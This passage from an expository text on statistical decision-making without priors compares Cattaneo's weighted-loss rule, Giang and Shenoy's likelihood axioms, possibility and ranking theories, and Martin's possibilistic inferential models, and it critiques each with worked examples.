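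All three of his scores meet these conditions. Plain minimax fails the third because it gives the worst case full weight however badly that case fits the data. The second condition rules out any prior that favours some hypotheses over others. With infinitely many hypotheses, this condition rules out practically every Bayesian rule, because no prior stays the same under every relabelling.

But on a finite list of hypotheses, a Bayesian with equal priors also satisfies all three conditions, so they don't support taking the largest product rather than the average. The weighted-loss rule does have one advantage over equal priors, because splitting a hypothesis by whether there is life on Mars leaves the largest product unchanged.

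The theory can also use prior information. In *Likelihood-Based Statistical Decisions*, Cattaneo (2005) says that anyone who can define a prior probability and would give it the same status as the statistical models should define one. The prior and the models then form one larger model, and the weighted-loss rule becomes the Bayesian rule of minimising posterior expected loss. A doctor who knows how common a disease is can therefore use that figure as a prior.

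People with vaguer information can start from a prior relative likelihood, as if they had already seen some data. A relative likelihood of 1 for every hypothesis represents complete ignorance, since every hypothesis has that value before anything is observed. With two hypotheses, though, the ratio of their prior relative likelihoods functions exactly as prior odds do. Suppose a doctor starts with 1 for "healthy" and 1/9,999 for "sick", and a positive test raises the value for "sick" to 19/9,999. If the loss is 10 for a missed case and 1 for a needless treatment, not treating scores 0.019 and treating scores 1, so the doctor sends the patient home, as a Bayesian would.

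### Thresholds set by the losses

The weighted-loss rule leads to the threshold rule when there are only two acts, accepting a hypothesis H and rejecting it. Let the loss be c₁ for rejecting H when it is true and c₂ for accepting it when it is false, with c₁ the larger. If H is composite, R(H) comes from the maximum rule. With α at 1, rejecting H scores c₁ × R(H). If the best supported hypothesis lies outside H, accepting H scores c₂ × 1. The chooser therefore rejects H when

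R(H) < c₂/c₁.

When α is 1 and a false rejection is 8 times as bad as a false acceptance, rejecting a hypothesis requires the data to favour some rival by a factor of more than 8. In general, the cutoff is (c₂/c₁)^(1/α), so setting α to 1/2 would raise it to 64. The region rule requires a factor of 1/β whatever the losses are, and the comparative rule requires only a factor above 1.

This shows where a threshold could come from without a prior. For two simple hypotheses, however, it is the same threshold a Bayesian with even prior odds would use. In the medical example, a doctor who starts from ignorance treats everyone who tests positive, as does a doctor who follows the comparative rule.

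The weighted-loss rule also resembles Grünwald's minimax choice with the e-posterior, which divides each loss by an e-value. But the reciprocal of a relative likelihood isn't an e-value, because it compares a hypothesis with whichever rival turns out to fit the data best. The weighted-loss rule therefore lacks Grünwald's limit on expected loss. Cattaneo acknowledges that rules of this kind can perform arbitrarily badly in particular problems when judged before the data come in.

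### Performance with large and small samples

Cattaneo proves that, under every criterion that meets the three conditions, the loss of the chosen act approaches the lowest loss available with probability 1 as data accumulate. The theorem assumes that the likelihood comes to concentrate on the true hypothesis and that losses vary smoothly between neighbouring hypotheses. It also requires bounded losses, but a second theorem relaxes this requirement. In standard estimation problems with symmetric losses, he shows that the estimates approach the truth as fast as possible.

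For tests, the theorem excludes cases where the truth lies on the boundary between the hypotheses. This exception is bigger than it seems because it includes hypotheses such as "this coin is exactly fair". That hypothesis lies entirely on the boundary, since a biased coin can be arbitrarily close to fair. For such a hypothesis, a constant threshold on the highest likelihood amounts to a constant significance level. If a false rejection is 8 times as bad as a false acceptance, the weighted-loss rule rejects a fair coin about 4% of the time, even after millions of tosses.

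In small samples, the criteria differ because the comparative rule ignores how bad different mistakes are. Suppose someone estimates a mean from normally distributed measurements, and overestimating it by any amount is nine times as bad as underestimating it by the same amount. Under the comparative rule, they report the average of the measurements, since that would have no loss if it were exactly right.

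With β at 1/2, the region rule keeps every mean within 1.18 standard errors of the average. An estimate 0.94 standard errors below the average makes the loss from overestimating the lowest of these means equal to the loss from underestimating the highest. With α at 1, the weighted-loss rule gives an estimate 1.05 standard errors below the average.

| Rule | Standard errors below the average | Reduction in expected loss |
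| --- | --- | --- |
| Comparative rule | 0 | – |
| Region rule, β = 1/2 | 0.94 | by a factor of 2.13 |
| Weighted-loss rule, α = 1 | 1.05 | by a factor of 2.21 |
| Best fixed adjustment | 1.28 | by a factor of 2.27 |

These factors are the same for every true mean and every sample size, so accounting for the losses more than halves the expected loss.

Cattaneo's other example resembles the captured-tank problem. A number falls at random between 0 and an unknown maximum, and the loss is the error in estimating that maximum, as a proportion of it. Given a single observation, the weighted-loss rule multiplies it by about 1.21 and the region rule by 4/3. The best possible multiplier is the square root of 2. Compared with reporting the observation unchanged, these three multipliers reduce the expected loss by factors of 1.16, 1.20 and 1.21. An army that captured tank 2176 would prepare for about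 2,630 tanks under the weighted-loss rule and about 2,900 under the region rule, instead of 2,176.

In both examples, the best estimate is the one a Bayesian would make with a standard "uninformative" prior. The results are good evidence for taking the losses into account, but not for taking the largest product rather than averaging.

The weighted-loss rule has an advantage over maximum likelihood when data are very scarce. After one toss that lands heads, the maximum likelihood estimate of the chance of heads is 100%. If the loss is the squared error, the weighted-loss rule gives 75%. With that estimate, the product of loss and likelihood is (1/4)² × 1 = 1/16 if the true chance is 100%, and (1/2)² × 1/4 = 1/16 if the true chance is 25%. Raising or lowering the estimate would increase one of the two products. After many tosses, the rule's estimate is nearly the same as the proportion of heads.

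The weighted-loss method also gives sensible answers where standard methods can fail. Cattaneo estimates the variance of the true averages of three groups, using three measurements from each. The usual estimate can be negative, which is impossible for a variance, and the maximum likelihood estimate can be zero. The weighted-loss estimate is always positive, and its expected loss is lower than that of either alternative for every true value.

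### Giang and Shenoy's axioms

Cattaneo starts with ways of scoring acts. Giang and Shenoy's *Decision Making on the Sole Basis of Statistical Likelihood* (2005) starts instead with conditions on preferences, as John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern did when they derived expected utility from preferences among lotteries.

In Giang and Shenoy's theory, a lottery is a list of prizes, each with a relative likelihood. If several hypotheses lead to the same prize, the prize takes the highest of their relative likelihoods. Prizes run from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The simplest lottery is a ticket that gives 1 under some hypotheses and 0 under the rest. The pair (λ, μ) describes this ticket, where λ is the relative likelihood of winning, μ is that of losing, and at least one of them is always 1. For example, after a positive test with a likelihood ratio of 19, a ticket that wins if the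 patient is sick is (1, 0.05).

The five axioms are:

1. *Order.* One can compare any two lotteries, and the comparisons are transitive.
2. *Reduction.* A lottery whose prizes are themselves lotteries is as good as a single lottery over the final prizes. To find the relative likelihood of a final prize, one multiplies the relative likelihoods along each route to it and takes the highest product.
3. *Substitution.* Replacing a prize with an equally good one makes no difference.
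4. *Equivalent tickets.* Every prize is exactly as good as some ticket.
5. *Monotonicity.* Ticket (λ, μ) is at least as good as ticket (λ′, μ′) exactly when λ ≥ λ′ and μ ≤ μ′.

In *Statistical Decisions Using Likelihood Information Without Prior Probabilities* (2013, first presented in 2002), Giang and Shenoy defend the fifth axiom by imagining a measurement from a normal distribution whose mean is either −1 or 1, and a ticket that pays if the mean is −1. It would be irrational to pay 20 cents for the ticket after a measurement of −3 but 70 cents after a measurement of 1, because under any prior short of certainty, the ticket's expected payout is higher after the measurement of −3. They add that p-values rank the two cases in the same order.

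The representation theorem shows that preferences satisfy the axioms if and only if one can rank lotteries by pairs of numbers as follows. Each prize i has the pair (aᵢ, bᵢ) of its equivalent ticket. If πᵢ is the relative likelihood of prize i, the utility of the lottery is

(the highest πᵢ × aᵢ, the highest πᵢ × bᵢ).

The first number in each pair measures how good the lottery is, and the second measures how bad it is. The scale runs from (0, 1), the worst, through (1, 1) in the middle, to (1, 0), the best. The calculation has the same form as an expected utility, except that it takes the largest product instead of adding the products.

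### The prior in a betting price

To use the theorem, one has to know which ticket is equivalent to each prize. Giang and Shenoy find this by asking the highest price a person would pay for a ticket. If the person would pay at most x for ticket (λ, μ), then a sure prize of x has the pair (λ, μ).

A Bayesian would pay x for that ticket if their prior probability of winning were the number ρ for which

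x/(1 − x) = (λ/μ) × ρ/(1 − ρ).

This is the odds form of Bayes' theorem, so the price implies a prior. If the data favour neither side, λ equals μ and ρ equals x. Someone who pays 0.40 for such a ticket acts as if the probability of winning were 40%. Giang and Shenoy interpret a value below one half as aversion to ambiguity, a value above one half as a liking for it, and one half as neutrality.

But ρ is not a prior probability for either hypothesis. The same person might also pay 0.40 for a ticket that pays if the other hypothesis is true. The first purchase suggests a prior of 40% for the first hypothesis, while the second suggests a prior of 60% for that same hypothesis. The person assigns the low probability to winning, whichever hypothesis the ticket pays on.

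Their main example is a manufacturer that repairs travel clocks. A broken clock either needs cleaning, which costs $0.20, or has damaged works, which cost $0.50 to replace. If the manufacturer cleans a damaged clock first, it pays for both, or $0.70. The customer reports one of three symptoms. For a manufacturer neutral towards ambiguity, with utility equal to 1 minus the cost in dollars, the results are:

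| Symptom | Relative likelihood of dirt | Relative likelihood of damage | Utility of cleaning first | Utility of replacing the works |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Has stopped | 0.14 | 1 | (0.43, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Keeps time erratically | 1 | 0.5 | (1, 0.5) | (1, 1) |
| Runs only for a limited period | 1 | 0.2 | (1, 0.25) | (1, 1) |

The manufacturer therefore replaces the works if the clock has stopped and otherwise cleans it first. Cattaneo's weighted-loss rule gives the same policy, and so does a Bayesian calculation for any prior probability of dirt between 25% and 82%. Under minimax, the manufacturer would replace the works of every clock, because that never costs more than $0.50.

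### A later set of axioms

*A new axiomatization for likelihood gambles* (Giang, 2012) derives a similar theory from weaker axioms, modelled on Niels Erik Jensen's axioms for expected utility. Giang argues that ρ describes the person betting, not the coins or dice, and assumes it is the same in every bet. One can then calculate a price for any lottery.

The prices are often close to those of a Bayesian. Suppose someone sees ten tosses of a coin with an unknown bias and can then buy a ticket that pays 1 if the next toss lands heads:

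| Heads in ten tosses | Price with neutral ρ | Price with a uniform prior |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 6 | 0.550 | 0.583 |
| 8 | 0.751 | 0.750 |
| 10 | 0.963 | 0.917 |

The weaker axioms also allow what Giang calls "stickiness", where a person treats the favoured hypothesis as true once the likelihood ratio is large enough. For example, they might consider the ticket (1, 0.01), and any ticket with a higher ratio, to be as good as a sure prize of 1. This is the threshold rule with a threshold of 100, and Giang compares it to how researchers select a model once its likelihood ratio passes a fixed value.

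It gives the threshold rule a place in an axiomatic theory, but the person would then be indifferent between having $1 and having a ticket that pays $1 or nothing. Trading the dollar for the ticket can't gain them anything and may lose them the dollar.

### One strong hypothesis against ten weaker ones

In both theories, a composite hypothesis gets the likelihood of its best-fitting simple hypothesis. This matters when many rivals fit moderately well. Suppose one hypothesis has a relative likelihood of 1 and ten rivals have 0.6 each. Someone has to bet at even stakes for or against the first.

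Suppose one of eleven hypotheses has a relative likelihood of 1 and the other ten each have 0.6. Under the weighted-loss rule, betting on the first hypothesis has a weighted loss of 0.6 and betting against it has a loss of 1, so the person bets on it. A neutral person in Giang and Shenoy's theory would pay up to 1/1.6 = 0.625 for a ticket that pays 1 if that hypothesis is true. With equal priors for all eleven hypotheses, its probability is 1/(1 + 10 × 0.6) = 1/7. If the eleven hypotheses were true equally often over many such problems, the person would lose six bets out of seven.

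A defender can say that equal priors for the eleven are arbitrary, because the ten rivals might be a single hypothesis that someone has divided according to irrelevant details. If that hypothesis and the favourite have equal priors, the probability of the favourite is 1/1.6 = 0.625, which is the price in Giang and Shenoy's theory. So using the maximum is right if the ten are one possibility, and badly wrong if they are ten separate possibilities that were each as plausible as the favourite at the start. The likelihoods are the same in both cases, so we can't tell from them which case holds.

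Giang and Shenoy justify the maximum by its long use in statistics, going back to a 1928 paper by Neyman and Pearson, and by its good results in large samples. But in large samples the false rivals' relative likelihoods usually fall towards zero, so ten of them together add little more than one does. Their argument from what they call stochastic dominance, a comparison of expected payouts under every prior, doesn't justify the maximum either. It supports the fifth axiom in bets between two simple hypotheses, but the ten rivals are combined by taking the maximum.

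Gandenberger's tailored hypotheses cause an extreme form of the same problem. After one run of the machine with ten tickets, a neutral person would pay 0.999 for a bet that the machine follows a fixed rule, whatever set it selected. Under Cattaneo's weights, a person would avoid acting on the fixed rule only if wrongly believing in it were more than 1,024 times as bad as wrongly believing in random selection. Starting each fixed rule with a low relative likelihood would work better, but that is a prior judgement about how plausible such rules are.

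### Ties between unequal acts

Suppose two hypotheses both have a relative likelihood of 1. One act has a loss of 10 under the first hypothesis and 1 under the second, and another act has losses of 10 and 2. Both acts have a weighted-loss score of 10, although the first act dominates the second.

This happens because taking the maximum discards every product except the largest. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, if one lottery is strictly better than another, it remains strictly better after both are mixed with the same third lottery in the same proportions. Giang and Shenoy prove only that it remains at least as good, and note that the strict version fails in their theory. In the example, the shared loss of 10 corresponds to the third lottery.

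Their theory produces even odder ties. On a scale where a loss of 10 has utility 0 and no loss has utility 1, a sure loss of 5 has the pair (1, 1) for a neutral person. An act that loses 10 under one hypothesis and 5 under the other also has the pair (1, 1), so the person is indifferent between losing 5 for certain and losing either 5 or 10.

Cattaneo recommends discarding dominated acts when several acts tie, which selects (10, 1) over (10, 2). But both acts also tie with (2, 10), which neither dominates. The repaired rule therefore ranks (10, 1) above (10, 2) but ranks both equal to (2, 10). This violates transitivity, as deleting dominated acts before applying maximin did. Discarding dominated acts doesn't help with near ties either. The weighted-loss rule ranks an act with losses of 9.9 and 9.9 above one with losses of 10 and 1, even though the first act's loss is only 0.1 lower under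 one hypothesis and 8.9 higher under the other.

The rule's decision can also change when the same loss is added to every act. Suppose a patient tests negative, so that "sick" has a relative likelihood of 1/19. If missing the disease has a loss of 100, not treating scores 5.3 and treating scores 1, so the doctor treats. If the patient must also pay a fee of 10 whatever the doctor does, the doctor does not treat, because treating now scores 11 and not treating scores 10. The score for not treating is the larger of its two weighted losses, which are 10 if the patient is healthy and 110/19, or about 5.8, if the patient is sick.

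Cattaneo replies that a loss in statistics is usually a relative quantity, so adding a constant changes the problem. Measuring losses as regrets removes the fee, but then adding a new option can change how the old ones compare. He also describes a version of the rule in which a fee does not change how the acts rank. For each level of loss, it takes the highest relative likelihood of any hypothesis under which the act loses more than that level, then adds up these likelihoods over all levels. Treating scores 11 and not treating scores 15.3, so the doctor treats with or without the fee.

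### Buying, selling and sure loss

Suppose the person described earlier, who values a ticket at 0.40 when the data favour neither of two hypotheses, would also sell a ticket at that price. A bookmaker can then buy one ticket on each hypothesis from them for a total of 0.80. The person has to pay out 1 whichever hypothesis is true, so they always lose 0.20.

The natural reply is that buying and selling prices may differ. Giang and Shenoy define the price as the most someone would pay, and a cautious person who pays at most 0.40 might demand 0.60 to sell. Selling both tickets would then bring in 1.20, more than the payout.

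This reply protects the person from a bookmaker who buys tickets, but not from one who sells them. Suppose the data are equally probable under three hypotheses. A ticket on any one of them is (1, 1), because the highest relative likelihood is 1 for both winning and losing. The person pays 0.40 for it, as before, so three tickets, one on each hypothesis, cost 1.20 and pay back exactly 1. A neutral person pays 1.50 for the same three tickets. A more cautious person pays less, but anyone who would pay a fixed amount above zero for such a ticket will overpay once there are enough hypotheses.

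Cattaneo's weighted-loss rule has the same fault without any question of prices. Suppose two hypotheses are equally supported, and a firm will lose 3 on one contract if the first is true and 3 on another contract if the second is true. Insurance for either contract costs 2. Taking each contract separately, the firm compares a worst loss of 3 with a certain loss of 2 and buys the insurance. It spends 4 in total, although without insurance it would have lost exactly 3 whichever hypothesis was true. No prior would make both purchases worthwhile, since each hypothesis would need a probability above two thirds.

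Cattaneo acknowledges that the best choices in two separate problems need not be the best choices when their losses are added together. The firm can avoid the sure loss by putting both contracts in one table, where buying no insurance has the lowest score. Someone who considers all three tickets as a package won't pay more than 1 for them. But the firm would also have to include every other decision whose results depend on the same hypotheses. A Bayesian can treat the contracts separately because the expected total loss is the sum of the expected losses from each contract.

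The weighted-loss rule can also recommend one plan before a test and a different choice after the result. Suppose a doctor may treat a randomly chosen share of patients, and a missed case has a loss of 10. If the doctor uses the rule to choose a whole plan before testing anyone, it selects the same plan as minimax regret, which is to treat 31% of those who test negative. If the doctor applies the rule after a negative result, it recommends treating 34%. A Bayesian's best plan before the test agrees with the best choice after it, because both minimise expected loss with the same prior.

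## Possibility measures, ranking functions and votes among hypotheses

Cattaneo, Giang and Shenoy all give a composite hypothesis the relative likelihood of its best-fitting member. Possibility theory uses the maximum in the same way for uncertainty from any source, including expert opinion and everyday expectation. It also leads to a version of the comparative rule that compares each pair of acts by a vote among the hypotheses.

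### Possibility, surprise and rank

A possibility measure Π gives every hypothesis a number from 0 to 1. A hypothesis has possibility 0 if the person rules it out, and 1 if nothing they know counts against it. At least one hypothesis on a complete list must have possibility 1, and

Π(A or B) = the larger of Π(A) and Π(B).

The necessity of A is N(A) = 1 − Π(not A). Suppose a mechanic gives possibility 1 to a flat battery, 0.6 to a blown fuse and 0.2 to faulty wiring, and is sure that exactly one of these is to blame. Then "fuse or wiring" has possibility 0.6, so "battery" has necessity 0.4. A possibility of 1 is weak support for a hypothesis, because its negation can also have possibility 1. Someone who knows nothing gives every hypothesis possibility 1 and necessity 0.

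Lotfi Zadeh introduced possibility theory under that name in 1978, but the economist G. L. S. Shackle had used much the same scale in reverse around 1950. Shackle graded each outcome by its potential surprise, which is how surprised the person would be if it happened. The potential surprise of "A or B" is the lower of the values for A and B, and any number of rival outcomes can have zero potential surprise. On a scale from 0 to 1, the potential surprise of A is 1 − Π(A), where Π(A) is the possibility of A.

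There are two ways to update a possibility measure when one learns that B is true. In the numerical version, one divides by Π(B), so that Π(A|B) = Π(A and B)/Π(B). In the ordinal version, one raises the most possible hypotheses within B to 1 and leaves the others in B as they were. Giang and Shenoy compare the two on a measurement of 1.4 from a normal distribution with an unknown mean and standard deviation, using relative likelihoods as possibilities:

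| Mean | Standard deviation | Possibility | After learning that the standard deviation is 1.5, numerical | Ordinal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0.41 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1.5 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.70 | 1 | 1 |

With a standard deviation of 1.5, the likelihood ratio of mean 0 to mean 1 is 0.67. Giang and Shenoy use the numerical version because only that version preserves this ratio. The ordinal version suits people whose numbers only rank the hypotheses, since dividing such numbers is meaningless.

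The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn devised ranking functions in 1982 to describe how firmly people hold beliefs and how they revise them. A rank is a degree of disbelief, usually a whole number. At least one possibility has rank 0, "A or B" takes the lower of the two ranks, and a person believes A if "not A" has a rank above 0. To update, one subtracts:

rank(A|B) = rank(A and B) − rank(B).

One can read a rank as a rough order of magnitude. In the medical example, one person in 10,000 has the disease, so "sick" starts at rank 4 and "healthy" at 0. A positive result has rank 0 for a sick patient and about 1 for a healthy one, because a healthy patient has a 5% chance of testing positive. After one positive result, "sick and positive" has rank 4 and "healthy and positive" has rank 1. Subtracting 1 from both leaves "sick" at 3 and "healthy" at 0, so the doctor still believes that the patient is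 healthy. After four positives the two ranks are equal, and after a fifth the doctor believes the patient is sick. The exact calculation gave a 93% probability of disease after four positives, so the rounding delays the conclusion by about one test.

Ranks are negative logarithms of possibilities, so subtracting ranks is equivalent to the numerical update. The initial rank of 4 functions like prior odds here, as a prior relative likelihood did in Cattaneo's theory.

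### Optimistic and pessimistic utilities

Didier Dubois and Henri Prade proposed two ways to score an act when both possibilities and utilities lie on a scale from 0 to 1:

- the *pessimistic utility* is the smallest value, over all states, of the larger of u and 1 − π;
- the *optimistic utility* is the largest value, over all states, of the smaller of u and π.

Here u is the utility of the act's result in a state, and π is the possibility of that state. On the pessimistic score, a bad result counts fully in a state with possibility 1 and hardly at all in a state with possibility close to 0.

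Savage's best-known example of a decision concerns a cook who has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth that may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a cup first, or throw it away. The utilities below are invented, but they follow the natural order of the results:

| | Egg is good | Egg is rotten |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Into the bowl | 1 | 0 |
| Into a cup | 0.8 | 0.5 |
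| Throw away | 0.3 | 0.6 |

If "good" has possibility 1, the pessimistic utilities are:

| Possibility of "rotten" | Into the bowl | Into a cup | Throw away |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

A pessimistic cook uses the bowl when "rotten" is barely possible and the cup when it is quite possible. In the last row both states have possibility 1, and the pessimistic rule reduces to maximin. An optimistic cook uses the bowl in every row, because that act scores 1 whenever a good egg has possibility 1.

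Dubois, Prade and Sabbadin (2013), in *Qualitative Decision Theory with Sugeno Integrals*, derive scores of this kind from axioms about preferences between acts, as Savage did for expected utility. Both utilities are special cases of the Sugeno integral, which is a kind of median, whereas expected utility is an average. Dubois and colleagues intend these utilities for decisions made only once. *A Qualitative Linear Utility Theory for Spohn's Theory of Epistemic Beliefs* (2013) develops a similar theory for ranks without assuming that the chooser is either cautious or bold. This theory can reproduce the pessimistic cook's choices.

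The tie in the second row points to a weakness. When "rotten" has possibility 0.3, all results below 0.7 in that state give the same score. If a neighbour promised to replace any spoiled eggs, raising the result of using the bowl in that state from 0 to 0.6, the score would still be 0.7. The cook would be indifferent to the promise, although it makes the result better if the egg is rotten and worse in no state.

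The scores also need a common scale. The cook has to judge whether a possibility of 0.3 is low enough to offset a drawback of a given size, and it is not obvious what that comparison means. Some of the same researchers therefore looked for a rule that doesn't require comparing a possibility with a utility.

### Letting the states vote

Their rule is to prefer act f to act g if the states where f does better are together more plausible than the states where g does better. It uses only the order of the two results in each state, so it needs no numerical utilities. Suppose a set of states is as plausible as its most plausible member, and one state is more plausible than all the others. The chooser then prefers whichever act does better in that state. This is the comparative rule, improved so that when two acts do equally well in the most plausible state, the chooser compares them in the next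 most plausible state where they differ.

With additive weights, the rule can go wrong. Take three states and three acts:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Act f | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Act g | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Act h | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Suppose the states have weights of 0.36, 0.33 and 0.31, or alternatively possibilities of 1, 0.9 and 0.8.

| Comparison | States for the first act | States for the second act | Total weights | Possibilities |
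| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| f against g | 1 and 3 | 2 | 0.67 to 0.33 | 1 to 0.9 |
| g against h | 1 and 2 | 3 | 0.69 to 0.31 | 1 to 0.8 |
| h against f | 2 and 3 | 1 | 0.64 to 0.36 | 0.9 to 1 |

With weights, f beats g, g beats h and h beats f, so the chooser would pay for each exchange and end up with the option they started with. With possibilities, state 1 decides every comparison, so f beats both g and h, and g beats h.

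The circle appears because the rule counts a gain of 2 in one state as no more than a gain of 1 in another. Treating the weights as probabilities does not cause it, since someone who maximised expected utility with the same weights would score the acts 2.03, 2.02 and 1.95, and would have no circle.

The Marquis de Condorcet described this pattern in voting in the eighteenth century. If the states are voters and the weights are numbers of votes, the first voter ranks the acts f, g, h, the second ranks them g, h, f, and the third ranks them h, f, g. Each act then loses to another by a majority. *Qualitative Models for Decision Under Uncertainty without the Commensurability Assumption* (2013) describes the rule as a counterpart of majority voting and notes that strict preference is transitive when plausibility is a possibility or necessity measure, but not when it is a probability.

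### Why transitivity requires possibility

In *Qualitative Decision Theory with preference relations and comparative uncertainty*, Dubois, Fargier and Perny prove that this kind of vote is the only rule available to a chooser who can use only the order of results and the comparative plausibility of events. They then ask what plausibility must be like for strict preference to be transitive.

The main step compares the three acts f, g and h. Suppose states 1 and 3 together are more plausible than state 2, so f beats g, and states 1 and 2 together are more plausible than state 3, so g beats h. Transitivity then requires f to beat h. Since f does better than h only in state 1, state 1 alone must be more plausible than states 2 and 3 together.

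The same argument applies to any three mutually exclusive events. So if a state is more plausible than each of a hundred others, it is more plausible than all hundred combined. Possibility measures meet this condition because the possibility of a set of states is the maximum of the possibilities of its members. Probabilities meet it only in special cases, such as 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, where each state is more probable than all the less probable ones combined. *Qualitative decision theory* (2002) therefore concludes that the ordinal approach, though it keeps many of Savage's axioms, conflicts with representing uncertainty by probability.

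*Decision-making Under Ordinal Preferences and Comparative Uncertainty* (2013) gives an early form of the theorem, first presented in 1997, that represents plausibility by a family of possibility measures. The chooser prefers act f to act g only if every measure in the family favours f, which leaves many pairs of acts incomparable. Adding a condition called rational monotony reduces the family to a single measure. Roughly, the condition requires a person who expects A to go on expecting it after learning C, unless they had expected C to be false. Dubois, Fargier and Perny reach a single necessity measure by adding conditions of unanimity and anonymity instead.

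The mathematics is the same as in theories of default reasoning, where one concludes that a bird can fly until one learns that it is a penguin. Such reasoning relies on what is normally true and sets exceptions aside. That is convenient for drawing conclusions, but a decision may depend mainly on a rare exception.

### Ties or a dictator

In 1969 Allan Gibbard proved a theorem about voting rules that rank each pair of options separately, respect unanimity and have transitive strict preferences. Under any such rule, some group of voters gets its way whenever its members agree, and each member can veto a strict preference against their own. Here the voters are states, and transitivity gives this power to the states with possibility 1. If indifference must also be transitive, then by Kenneth Arrow's earlier theorem the group has only one member, a dictator.

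If several states have possibility 1, the vetoes produce ties. With two such states, an act that pays (100, 0) ties with one that pays (0, 1). An act that pays (90, 0) also ties with (0, 1), but (100, 0) dominates (90, 0), so indifference isn't transitive. The chooser is also indifferent between buying and not buying a 99-cent ticket that returns $1 in the first state, and likewise for a 99-cent ticket on the second. Someone who bought both would lose 98 cents in either state.

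These faults can disappear when a single state is most plausible. If no two states are equally plausible, the chooser ranks acts by their results in the most plausible state, breaks ties by the next most plausible, and so on. This ranking is transitive and respects dominance. But if three states have possibilities of 1, 0.9 and 0.8, the chooser prefers an act that pays 1 in the first state and nothing in the others to an act that pays nothing in the first and 100 in each of the others. A doctor who follows this rule and finds "healthy" slightly more plausible than "sick" leaves the patient untreated, whether a missed case does 10 units of harm or a million. Over a fixed set of results, such a chooser acts like a Bayesian who thinks each state vastly more probable than all the less plausible ones together.

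Researchers in this field acknowledge the weaknesses of its decision criteria. Dubois and Fargier's survey, *Qualitative decision rules under uncertainty*, describes the available criteria as indecisive, too adventurous because they focus on the most plausible states, or too coarse to distinguish between acts. Benferhat, Dubois and colleagues, in *Decision, Non-monotonicreasoning, possibilistic logic*, write that the purely ordinal approach "turns out to be ineffective for practical decision".

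Breaking ties by counting the equally plausible states on each side can bring back the cycle. If all three states in the table have possibility 1, every comparison is decided by two votes to one.

A better refinement starts from the pessimistic utility and keeps the information that taking a maximum or minimum discards. For each state, the cook writes down both u and 1 − π, the larger first. When "rotten" has possibility 0.3, it is the worst state for both acts, giving (0.7, 0) for the bowl and (0.7, 0.5) for the cup. The first numbers are equal and the second is higher for the cup, so the cook uses the cup. If the worst states had matched exactly, the cook would have compared the next worst. Hélène Fargier and Régis Sabbadin showed in 2005 that this refined ranking respects dominance and agrees with an expected utility, for suitable probabilities and utilities that fall away very steeply.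 The refinement therefore breaks the ties by making the cook behave like someone with a prior.

### Possibilities with error rates

The theorems on voting don't settle where the possibilities come from. The statistician Ryan Martin derives them from data in a way that controls how often they mislead. Relative likelihoods already obey the rules for possibility, but Martin (2025), in *Possibilistic inferential models*, objects that using them directly gives no control over error rates. He uses them only to rank the hypotheses, and then recalibrates. To find the possibility of a simple hypothesis H, one

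1. calculates the relative likelihood of H on the data observed;
2. finds the probability, if H is true, of data on which its relative likelihood would be that low or lower.

The possibility of a composite hypothesis is the highest possibility of any simple hypothesis it contains. The result is a p-value based on the relative likelihood that also follows the rules of possibility measures. If a hypothesis is true, the chance that its possibility is α or less is at most α. Martin points out that this holds even for a true hypothesis that an adversary picks after seeing the data.

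The calculation handles the trick deck well. Suppose the list contains a normal deck and all 52 kinds of trick deck, and the card drawn is the ace of diamonds. The relative likelihood of a normal deck is 1/52, but it would have been 1/52 for any card, so its possibility is 1. The deck of 52 aces of diamonds also has possibility 1, and the other trick decks have possibility 0. The normal deck and the deck of aces both have necessity 0, so one card doesn't decide between them. If Clara's deck, named in advance, is the only rival on the list, the possibility of a normal deck falls to 1/52. The calculation therefore distinguishes Clara from Dan, as Mayo wanted, provided that Dan lists the rivals he would have proposed for other cards.

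The best supported hypothesis always has possibility 1, so Martin's method never leads anyone to reject it, whereas a test at the 5% level can. But the method violates the likelihood principle. After 3 tails in 12 tosses, the hypothesis that the coin is fair has a relative likelihood of 0.21 for both Ann and Ben, but its possibility is 0.146 under Ann's plan and 0.158 under Ben's. A later version that Martin builds from e-values satisfies the principle.

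His argument against using posterior probabilities instead relies on the false confidence theorem, which Balch, Martin and Ferson published in 2019. It covers any method that turns data into a smooth probability distribution over a continuous quantity, whatever the prior. For each such method, one can choose a false hypothesis that gets high probability as often as one likes. For example, given one measurement with a standard deviation of 1 and a flat prior, the hypothesis that the true mean is more than 0.01 away from 0 has a posterior probability of at least 99% whatever the measurement. If the mean is exactly 0, that hypothesis is false but still gets this high a probability every time, while its necessity exceeds 0.95 only about 5% of the time.

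A Bayesian can answer that someone who really thinks the mean could be anywhere should be nearly certain that it isn't very close to 0. Martin replies that the problem also affects ordinary-looking hypotheses. In his example, a line with intercept 0.3 and slope 0.1 crosses zero at −3. With 25 noisy observations, a standard default posterior often gives high probability to the false claim that it crosses to the right of −1. This is good evidence against relying on default priors to control error rates for every hypothesis. It is weaker evidence against a prior that someone has reason to believe, because the theorem concerns performance when a particular hypothesis is false, regardless of how often that happens.

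### Decisions with Martin's possibilities

Martin chooses the act with the smallest upper expected loss. This is the average, over all levels α between 0 and 1, of the act's largest loss among hypotheses with possibility above α. For example, after a positive medical test, "sick" has possibility 1 and "healthy" has possibility 0.05. The largest loss from treating is 1 for levels below 0.05, where both hypotheses count, and 0 for levels above it, where only "sick" counts, so the upper expected loss is 0.05. Not treating has an upper expected loss of 10, so the doctor treats.

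Martin (2025), in *Decision-theoretic properties of possibilistic inferential models*, argues that such scores will not be too optimistic compared with the assessment of an oracle who knows the truth. The proof goes back to Martin (2021), in *Inferential models and the decision-theoretic implications of the validity property*. The true hypothesis is among those considered at every level below its possibility, so the worst loss at those levels is at least the actual loss. The score is then at least the actual loss times the possibility of the true hypothesis, which is rarely small. For any α, the chance that some act's score is less than α times its actual loss is at most α.

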